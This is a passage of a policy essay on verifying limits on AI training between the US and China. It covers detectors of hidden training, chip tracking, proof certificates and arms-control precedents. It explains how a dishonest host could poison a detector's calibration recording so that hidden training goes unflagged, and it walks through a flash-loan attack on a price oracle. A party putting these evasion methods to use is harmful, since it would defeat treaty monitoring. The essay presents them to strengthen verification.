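The recordings of declared work form a reference record, which Kimpson compares to the template in warhead verification. The detector learns what declared work looks like from the first part of the record, and the second part sets the threshold. Kimpson spoiled each part to find out how the check fails.

When Kimpson left idling out of both parts, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure. It makes the detector useless, but the inspectors can see that something is wrong and make a new recording.

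The detector can also fail silently, even if nobody cheats. Kimpson fitted it to text generation alone, then included idling in the recordings that set the threshold. Because the detector had not been fitted to idling, idling scored high and raised the threshold from 0.569 to 0.786. Hidden training then scored below the threshold, and the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarm on declared text generation or idling, so inspectors would have thought it was working perfectly.

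A dishonest host could cause a silent failure by running a little training while the monitor makes the recording. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the second part of the recordings, which had 340 windows (about 28 minutes). Detection of the hidden run that most resembled declared work fell from 100 per cent to zero. The threshold is set so that about 5 per cent of the windows in this part lie above it, so once training makes up 5 per cent of them, the threshold rises to the level of the training.

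If the first part contains training, the detector learns to treat training as normal. Kimpson added 50 windows of training to the 680 windows the detector learned from, making training about 7 per cent of the total. The detector then flagged none of the windows in a separate run of *full fine-tuning*, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. It still caught a lighter kind of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Declared work caused no extra alarms in either case.

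Kimpson recommends that the monitor witness the recording and make sure the host can't train during it. The recording should also cover several sessions, because a detector based on a short recording from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. The monitor should then test the detector on declared work that wasn't used to build it.

He also recommends occasionally running known training on the chip to check whether the detector flags it. The working detector flagged all of it, while the one with the idling mistake flagged 0.17 per cent, so a single test would have exposed the mistake. But after the 90 seconds of training had spoiled the threshold, the detector still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training and missed the disguised run completely. The known training therefore has to resemble declared work as closely as a hidden run would.

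Witnessing the recording is the hardest of these remedies. The monitor would need a way to tell that the chip isn't training, which is what the sensor was meant to provide. With warheads, the monitor could take the first genuine item from a missile on duty. A data centre has no equivalent, but anyone can buy chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the monitor record permitted work on its own chips. This would work only if one chip's recordings are valid for another, and Kimpson's experiment can't show that they are because it used a single chip.

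The trusted cluster offers another solution. The recording lasts hours rather than months, so the monitor could re-run all the work the host declared for that period. Kimpson cites a study he wrote with Baker and Graham, which found that re-running declared work sharply reduces how much computing a host could hide despite power readings. The sensor would then rely on the cluster for its reference record, so a host that deceived the cluster could also deceive the sensor.

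### Chips outside the declared halls

Sensors and taps help only in buildings the monitor knows about. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) gives 10,000 H100 chips as the scale at which outsiders can detect a hidden site. The H100 is an earlier Nvidia chip of the same generation as the H200. The paper notes that this figure comes from a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at that scale but does not establish the smallest site that could be found. A hidden hall just below that size would be about as powerful as the declared one and, at full speed, could do nearly four times the treaty's quarterly cap.

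The monitor could instead track chips from the factory until they are destroyed. Baker and colleagues propose doing this by checking the location and owner of a random sample. If the host had moved 10,000 out of a million registered chips to a secret hall, checking 300 at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. This method relies on a complete register, which would have to include chips made before the agreement and any from the host's own factories.

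Some of these checks could work remotely. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes measuring how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 5 milliseconds is at most 500 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A host can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster. However, the method only shows the location of the chip's key, which someone may have copied, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing.

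*How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the United States and China would verify that each enforces the rules properly at home. This is a large omission for rivals, because a government that runs its own register of chips could leave out the ones it wants to hide.

### What rivals could use now

On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on how to turn the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. They describe three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

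Going by their names, each approach requires the monitor to trust something different. Oversight would include inspections, interviews and whistleblowers, so it relies on people. Proof would include zero-knowledge proofs about a computation, which rely on mathematics and on whatever supplied the inputs. Infrastructure would include attesting chips, taps and sensors, which rely on equipment and its custody. None of them could support a training limit alone, since a proof needs readings from equipment and people must inspect that equipment.

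Shih and colleagues also consider how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust. They say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, and contact with public authorities and industry. Joint research would be easier than it was for warheads, because engineers from both countries could attack the same sensor on a commercial chip running a public model without either government having to reveal a secret.

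Some claims could already be checked. According to the report on the May workshop, it is feasible with current methods to prove which version of a model is running, and AI companies have commercial reasons to want this. In a discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, one contributor suggests verifying inference first and relying on later audits of the models until methods for verifying training are ready. The study of chip exports says existing technology or procedures would be enough for its location checks. Interviews and whistleblower protection could start immediately.

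Zero-knowledge proofs are further from practical use. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that cryptography can already provide them for AI models. This is right in principle, but the workshop report says that such proofs have historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference they prove. Recent progress makes real-time proofs for the largest models plausible in the coming years. The report leaves evidence of how much computing was used in training to future research.

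Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress. An agreement signed today could therefore cover declared sites, the identity of models in use and the location of many chips. It could not yet enforce a cap of 2 × 10^25 operations on a determined host, because nobody has shown that the sensors or the re-running of training would work at that scale against a state.

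Developers of the equipment also need to know what the agreement would limit. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo asks companies and governments which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. Amodo supplied Kimpson's hardware and has a commercial interest in verification, but its request is reasonable. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin by recording the same declared work on many chips of the same type, which would show whether one chip's reference record is valid for another.

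## Does this shrink what rivals must trust, or move their disputes?

Shared recordings of declared work would give the two governments one less thing to argue about. But the monitor would still have to worry about the coil, the cable and the locked room, so certificates may move the rivals' disputes without reducing how much they must trust. Whether this is the case depends on what counts as having less to trust.

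### What would count as shrinking?

Certificates don't change the number of things a monitor must rely on, which is six either way. Without certificates, the monitor relies on an analyst (a person or an AI), the readings, the sensors, custody, the treaty's definitions and the search for hidden sites. With certificates, a checker replaces the analyst and a formal specification replaces the definitions. But this count is a crude test because it depends on how finely one divides the items. An AI analyst, for example, counts as one item but includes everything that went into building and running it.

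How much rivals must still trust matters less than what they must trust. The remaining sensors, data provenance and specifications may be simpler. Each side may be able to inspect them or supply its own, and may notice when they fail. The parties may also be able to settle questions about them before a crisis, while neither side knows whom the answer will favour.

| Premise | Simple enough to examine? | Can each side inspect it or supply its own? | Does a failure show? | Can the parties settle it before a crisis? |
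|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checker is sound | Yes for a ledger, less so for a proof kernel | Yes | Usually, when two checkers disagree or a later version rejects an old certificate | Yes |
| The readings arrive unaltered | The signatures are, the chips that hold the keys are not | Partly, because the signing units sit in the host's building | A changed reading shows, a stolen key does not | Mostly |
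| The sensor is accurate | Only if its designers kept it simple | Partly, through joint design and random choice of copies | Often not | Mostly, through joint calibration |
| Custody is unbroken | Tags and seals are | Partly, because the host holds the object | A broken seal shows, a copied one does not | No, since a war can break it at any time |
| The specification says what the parties agreed | The text is short, but its consequences are hard to foresee | Yes | Only when somebody finds the loophole | Partly |
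| Nothing relevant lies outside the covered sites | No | Each side has its own spies and satellites | No | No |

The checker is the only premise that does well on every criterion. The AI analyst it replaces would do badly on all of them, because nobody can examine it fully, each side suspects the other's, its mistakes look just like its correct answers, and the argument about it would start only after it had accused somebody. Replacing the analyst with the checker is therefore worthwhile, even though rivals must trust no fewer things.

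### The case for shrinkage

Certificates remove the kind of trust that rivals are least able to give. Rivals must still trust mostly sensors, seals and site visits, which inspectors have used for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well these methods worked for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American and Soviet limits on missiles and warheads, and test bans. The strongest verification system for each type of treaty had no known major failure and caught the few serious attempts at cheating that have come to light.

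"No known failure" excludes any violation that nobody found, and Baker wrote before the war that shut inspectors out of Iran's nuclear sites. Baker also lists failures by earlier, weaker systems. For years IAEA inspectors focused on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

For AI chips, Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that states have already managed. But inspectors would presumably still have to visit data centres to check that the chips' monitoring features were present and intact.

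Certificates could at least leave those inspectors more time for work that only they can do. At some nuclear fuel plants, the operator enters its operating data in a "mailbox" in near real time, and IAEA inspectors visit at short notice on random dates. The operator therefore commits to its figures before it knows when anyone will check them. If an AI certified every day that the figures were consistent, the inspectors could spend the whole visit measuring.

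### An error budget

Some invented figures show how much the exchange might be worth. They describe what could go wrong with one quarter's verdict on the hall of 10,000 chips.

| Source of error | With an analyst | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst or checker | 10% | 0.1% |
| Altered data | 1% | 1% |
| Sensor | 5% | 5% |
| Custody | 5% | 5% |
| Specification or definitions | 3% | 3% |
| Sum | 24% | 14.1% |

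The chance that something goes wrong is at most the sum, whether or not the failures are independent. It may be lower, because the sum counts a quarter twice if two things fail in it. Hidden sites would add the same amount to both columns. The certificate removes about two-fifths of the risk.

One can object that writing a formal specification introduces mistakes that an analyst reading plain words would have avoided. If these raised the 3 per cent to 12.9, they would cancel the gain. That would be a large increase, and the parties can guard against it with worked examples and separate formalisations. They can also read the specification, whereas an analyst's private reading of the treaty may be revealed only in an accusation.

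Engineers who argue that a critical system is safe must also add up their doubts. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building such arguments, they record each remaining doubt and add up how much the doubts matter. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to AI and warns against reading much into the total, because single doubts are hard to quantify and many small ones add up to a large one. A monitor that split its case into 100 premises with 1 per cent doubt about each would get a total of 100 per cent, which is uninformative. The paper also cites interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a poor opinion of such numbers and one had a good opinion.

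Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method, recommend using the totals only to compare arguments and decide where more work would help. The budget is good enough for that. It shows that the monitor should focus on sensors and custody, and halving every figure would not change this conclusion.

It helps to note how well supported each figure is. A 5 per cent failure rate measured on 1,000 seals deserves more weight than a guess of 5 per cent. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives an example in which lower confidence in a single assumption made the main conclusion less likely and the estimate of that likelihood less certain.

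### Where would a cheat attack?

In the budget, failures are accidental, but a host that wants to cheat will look for the weakest point. If each figure is instead the chance that an attack at that point succeeds, the host's best option with an analyst is to corrupt the analyst, which has a 10 per cent chance of success. With a certificate, its best option is to attack the sensor or the custody record, which has a 5 per cent chance.

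Once certificates stop the host from attacking the analyst, it will move its effort to the sensor. Losing the easier target can't by itself help the host, because it could already have attacked the sensor. The host would be back where it started only if its extra effort doubled its chance against the sensor, or if a long run of valid certificates led the monitor to send fewer inspectors. The monitor can prevent the second of these by writing the number of inspections into the treaty.

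Blockchain systems already combine reliable computation with unreliable inputs, and attackers have behaved much as the sceptic expects. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner can change it. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically when certain conditions hold. It can't check whether a ship has docked or what a currency costs, so it depends on a service called an *oracle* to supply such facts.

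*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025) describes the contradiction that arises when a blockchain contract needs outside facts. Blockchains are supposed to make trusted intermediaries unnecessary, but such a contract brings one back in the form of an oracle, which supplies those facts. Many computers check what happens on the blockchain, but according to *Formalizing Oracle Trust Models for blockchain-based business applications* (2022), an oracle's data bypass that check. Even an honest and well-programmed oracle may pass on data that were wrong at the source. Simmons left the same gap when he took the seismic sensor as given in his "complete technical solution".

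*Smart Contracts in the Real World* (2024) reports attacks on projects that relied on a single oracle, and a way of manipulating prices with *flash loans*, which the borrower takes out and repays within one transaction. Suppose a lending contract takes the price of a little-traded token from one small exchange. An attacker uses a flash loan to buy 100,000 tokens there for $320,000, driving the price from $1 to $10. The contract now values the tokens at $1 million and lends the attacker $700,000 against them. After repaying the flash loan, the attacker keeps about $380,000, and the lender keeps tokens that will soon be worth $1 each again.

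The contract ran as written, and $10 was the actual price on that exchange. But the attacker had manipulated that price, much as a host can make a sensor give accurate but misleading readings by moving it to an idle rack.

Contract designers can take prices from several oracles. If the contract uses the middle one of five prices, an attacker has to move at least three of them. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) concludes that decentralised oracles can resolve some of the concerns. Using several sources is harder under a treaty, because a popular currency has prices on many exchanges, while the hall has a limited number of power cables, all in the host's building. But the monitor can wait, unlike a smart contract, so a treaty should never attach an automatic penalty or reward to a checker's verdict.

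### Two sensors instead of one

The monitor can still put a second sensor in the hall. If two sensors are independent and each fails 5 per cent of the time, both fail at once 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05).

Sensors are rarely fully independent. If a shared cause, such as a faulty batch of chips, disables both sensors 1 per cent of the time, the chance that both fail rises to about 1.2 per cent, nearly all of it from the shared cause. The sum in the budget then falls from 14.1 to 10.3 per cent.

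When one cause makes several sensors fail together, engineers at nuclear power stations call it a common cause failure. According to an IAEA report on the stations' digital control systems, how to show that a system has none is still under discussion. Buying different sensors from different makers helps, but some shared causes have nothing to do with the hardware. For example, if a host secretly trains a model while the monitor is calibrating a current sensor and a heat sensor, it could spoil both calibrations.

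A second sensor also exposes failures that a single sensor would have hidden. If the two sensors are independent, exactly one fails about 9.5 per cent of the time, and their readings then disagree. The two governments have to argue about which reading is right. That is usually better than an undetected error, provided the treaty specifies how to settle the dispute, for example by using a third sensor or by having both sides test the two devices together within a week.

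### Monitoring that reveals too much

Two sensors also give the host more to worry about, since each may reveal something secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this worry is the main reason why states seldom limit their arms. In their model, one state could arm in secret and the other monitors it. Leaving out a factor for delay, the first state keeps to the deal if

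[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects a round that has not yet succeeded. S is the total the deal saves the two sides, and therefore the most the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the arming state gains by succeeding instead of being caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the arming state can expect to lose, and the right side is its temptation to arm.

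If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, the temptation is 5, and the deal holds if τ, the share of attempts the monitor catches, is at least 44 per cent. But suppose that monitoring that catches more than 30 per cent would also reveal so much about the host's defences that the monitor would rather attack than keep the deal. Then no level of monitoring suits both sides. If a better method raised that ceiling from 30 to 60 per cent, any level from 44 to 60 per cent would suit both.

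Certificates could help to raise the ceiling, which may be the best reason to think they shrink the problem. *Technology and politics* (Krass, 1985), a chapter of a book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a dispute that certificates might have eased. Missiles on test flights send measurements to the ground by radio. The United States could use the Soviet measurements to work out how much weight a missile could carry, which the SALT II treaty limited, but they also helped it to estimate the missile's accuracy, which the treaty did not limit. The two sides allowed encryption unless it "impedes verification", but never clearly defined those words. In 1984 President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much.

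With a zero-knowledge proof, the Soviet Union could have shown that the weight was legal without revealing the missile's accuracy. The United States would still have had to believe that the hidden measurements came from the missile's real instruments. The dispute would have moved to the sensor and become narrower, and the Americans could have partly tested the measurements by comparing the proven weight with their radar data on the flight.

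Coe and Vaynman's example of Iraq shows the limits of this remedy. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A more sophisticated proof would not have removed that danger, which came from having inspectors in the country at all.

In *Proving the Negative*, the War on the Rocks article about declared training runs, Daley (2026) fears that progress in one part of verification makes another part worse. A better AI finds more violations in the same data, but it also finds more secrets. It might work out from a series of signed totals how often a laboratory runs experiments. In response, the host releases less, the monitor becomes less sure and asks for more, and domestic opponents of the agreement cite the doubt as a reason to demand stricter monitoring. A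 technically better monitor could therefore make agreement harder.

The mechanism is plausible, though Daley argues for it without measuring it. Releasing less information by design is part of the answer. If the hall's host published only whether its total was under the cap, rivals would learn four bits a year from the certificates, and a zero-knowledge proof could guarantee that the certificates revealed nothing more, under its usual assumptions. But rivals would still learn far more from power lines, satellite images and what inspectors see than from the certificates.

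Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is to let the host check for itself what the monitor collected, kept and passed on. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this to work against a state. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks only in six narrow tasks.

### Who decides how much doubt is acceptable?

Even if the figure of 14.1 per cent were exact, the monitor would still have to decide whether it was low enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

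Krass concludes that no formula can settle such questions. The Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations reported good Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements on strategic weapons, while the Reagan administration emphatically rejected the agreements on the same evidence. In his view, arguments about verification are often really disagreements about military doctrine, and governments are more likely to interpret evidence according to their suspicions than to change their suspicions because of it.

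The figures in the test ban dispute fit this view. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Nixon and Ford administrations knew their estimates of Soviet yields could be wrong by a factor of two, and considered this good enough. They reasoned that repeated tests above the limit would be detected, and that a single undetected one would bring little advantage. The Reagan administration treated the same uncertainty as a fatal flaw.

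Van der Vink and Paine also quote a former Pentagon official on CORRTEX, the on-site method that the administration preferred. He wrote that its limitations "are regarded as virtues" by officials who hoped to delay a complete ban, because working on it took time away from monitoring such a ban. Opponents of a limit on AI training could use certificates in the same way, by insisting that nobody sign until the zero-knowledge proofs are fast and every kernel is free of bugs.

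Coe and Vaynman disagree with Krass about the cause. They argue that domestic politics causes trouble only because states refuse the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. An episode in van der Vink and Paine's account does not fit that explanation well, because the Soviet Union accepted the monitoring and a dispute over something else stopped it. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union agreed a few months later. By then the Americans had decided they could not supply the equipment because of export controls they had imposed over the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

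Krass's standard is that a monitor should be able to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The choice of standard can matter more than better equipment. In the hall, sensors that read just over 5 per cent low can hide a breach of the cap. If both governments agree that only a total above 3 × 10^25 would change the balance between them, the sensors would have to read about 37 per cent low to hide that much behind a reported 1.9 × 10^25, which is far easier to notice.

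A host will be tempted to use such a margin, and a government that values even a slight lead will reject it. Krass would leave small excesses to a standing commission of experts from both sides, and have governments make accusations only after the commission has finished its work.

### A dispute over whatever is left

Some opponents of arms control think none of this matters, because the other side will cheat whatever the rules are. A paper from NIPP (2026), an American policy institute, states that China wants limits on AI because "Beijing intends to cheat". It compares this alleged plan with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. The paper is advocacy, and no certificate can show what a government intends.

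A more moderate version of the claim is that a determined state will always dispute whichever premise the evidence has not settled. Arms control cases largely support this. At Khan Shaykhun, the argument moved from the chemistry to who had released the sarin. The argument over the 9M729 narrowed to the missile's range, and the one over the test ban narrowed to a formula.

The usual reply is that a narrower dispute is easier for others to judge, and that was true of the test ban. In 1988 officials told Congress that OTA's study, which had rated seismic methods about as highly as CORRTEX, was "flawed". When the committee asked them for technical evidence, they produced none. According to van der Vink and Paine, its chairman then took the unprecedented step of adding a foreword to the published hearing, calling the charges "unsupportable and unsubstantiated". Congress could show that the claim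 was unsupported because it concerned a method that outside scientists understood and could test.

But a narrower dispute is easier to judge only if other people can examine the evidence on the point that remains. They could not do that with the missile or at Khan Shaykhun. Even the test ban dispute lasted more than ten years, and it ended as relations between the two governments improved.

Certificates make some objections very easy to test. Anyone with the file can rerun a disputed check the same day, and a panel can read a disputed clause. But if the host claims that the sensor reads high, someone has to enter the building to test it, and the host controls access. A treaty should therefore set out who may test a disputed sensor, how soon, and what the other side may conclude if the host refuses.

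Daley suggests a similar precaution against invented doubts. Before the parties settle their treaty positions, a panel that both sides trust would test possible ways of cheating. The panel would disclose its funding, and other teams would repeat its work. An opponent who later called some evasion easy would have to address the measured results. Daley adds that the panel achieves little if the parties don't trust it.

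### States that cannot check for themselves

Most countries make no advanced chips and have few people who can read a formal proof. In the past they could only believe or disbelieve what a great power's intelligence agencies told them. Krass expected this to change slowly, because the two countries with most of the monitoring technology had no interest in giving up their monopoly.

With certificates, these countries can now run their own ledger checkers, and even a small state's verdict on the arithmetic will be as reliable as one from the United States or China. But they still can't open an AI chip or tell whether a sensor in a foreign data centre reads low.

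That would require an inspectorate that works for many states at once. IAEA inspectors may make their own measurements of nuclear material and check that a plant's instruments work and are correctly calibrated, so a country without a laboratory can rely on the agency's. Each inspected state has to agree to the inspectors the agency proposes. This rule would answer a complaint like Russia's about the British team leaders, but it also lets a host turn away the inspectors it fears most.

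The specification may be the greatest difficulty for these states. In 1977 several countries on the equator refused to accept that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had settled the rules for using space. They had a particular interest in those rules because satellites that stay above one point on the Earth have to orbit over the equator. Krass quotes their complaint that developing countries "could not count on adequate scientific advice" when the treaty was drafted. A state in that position could confirm for years that every certificate followed from the rules without ever having understood them. It needs its own experts present when the negotiators write the specification, and worked examples in plain language that its diplomats can test.

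The rivalry also gives states without such experts some assurance. If American and Chinese engineers have each tried to break a sensor and both governments accept it, other states have good reason to accept it too. This reasoning fails when the two powers want the same thing, such as a definition of training that exempts their own military halls but counts everyone else's.
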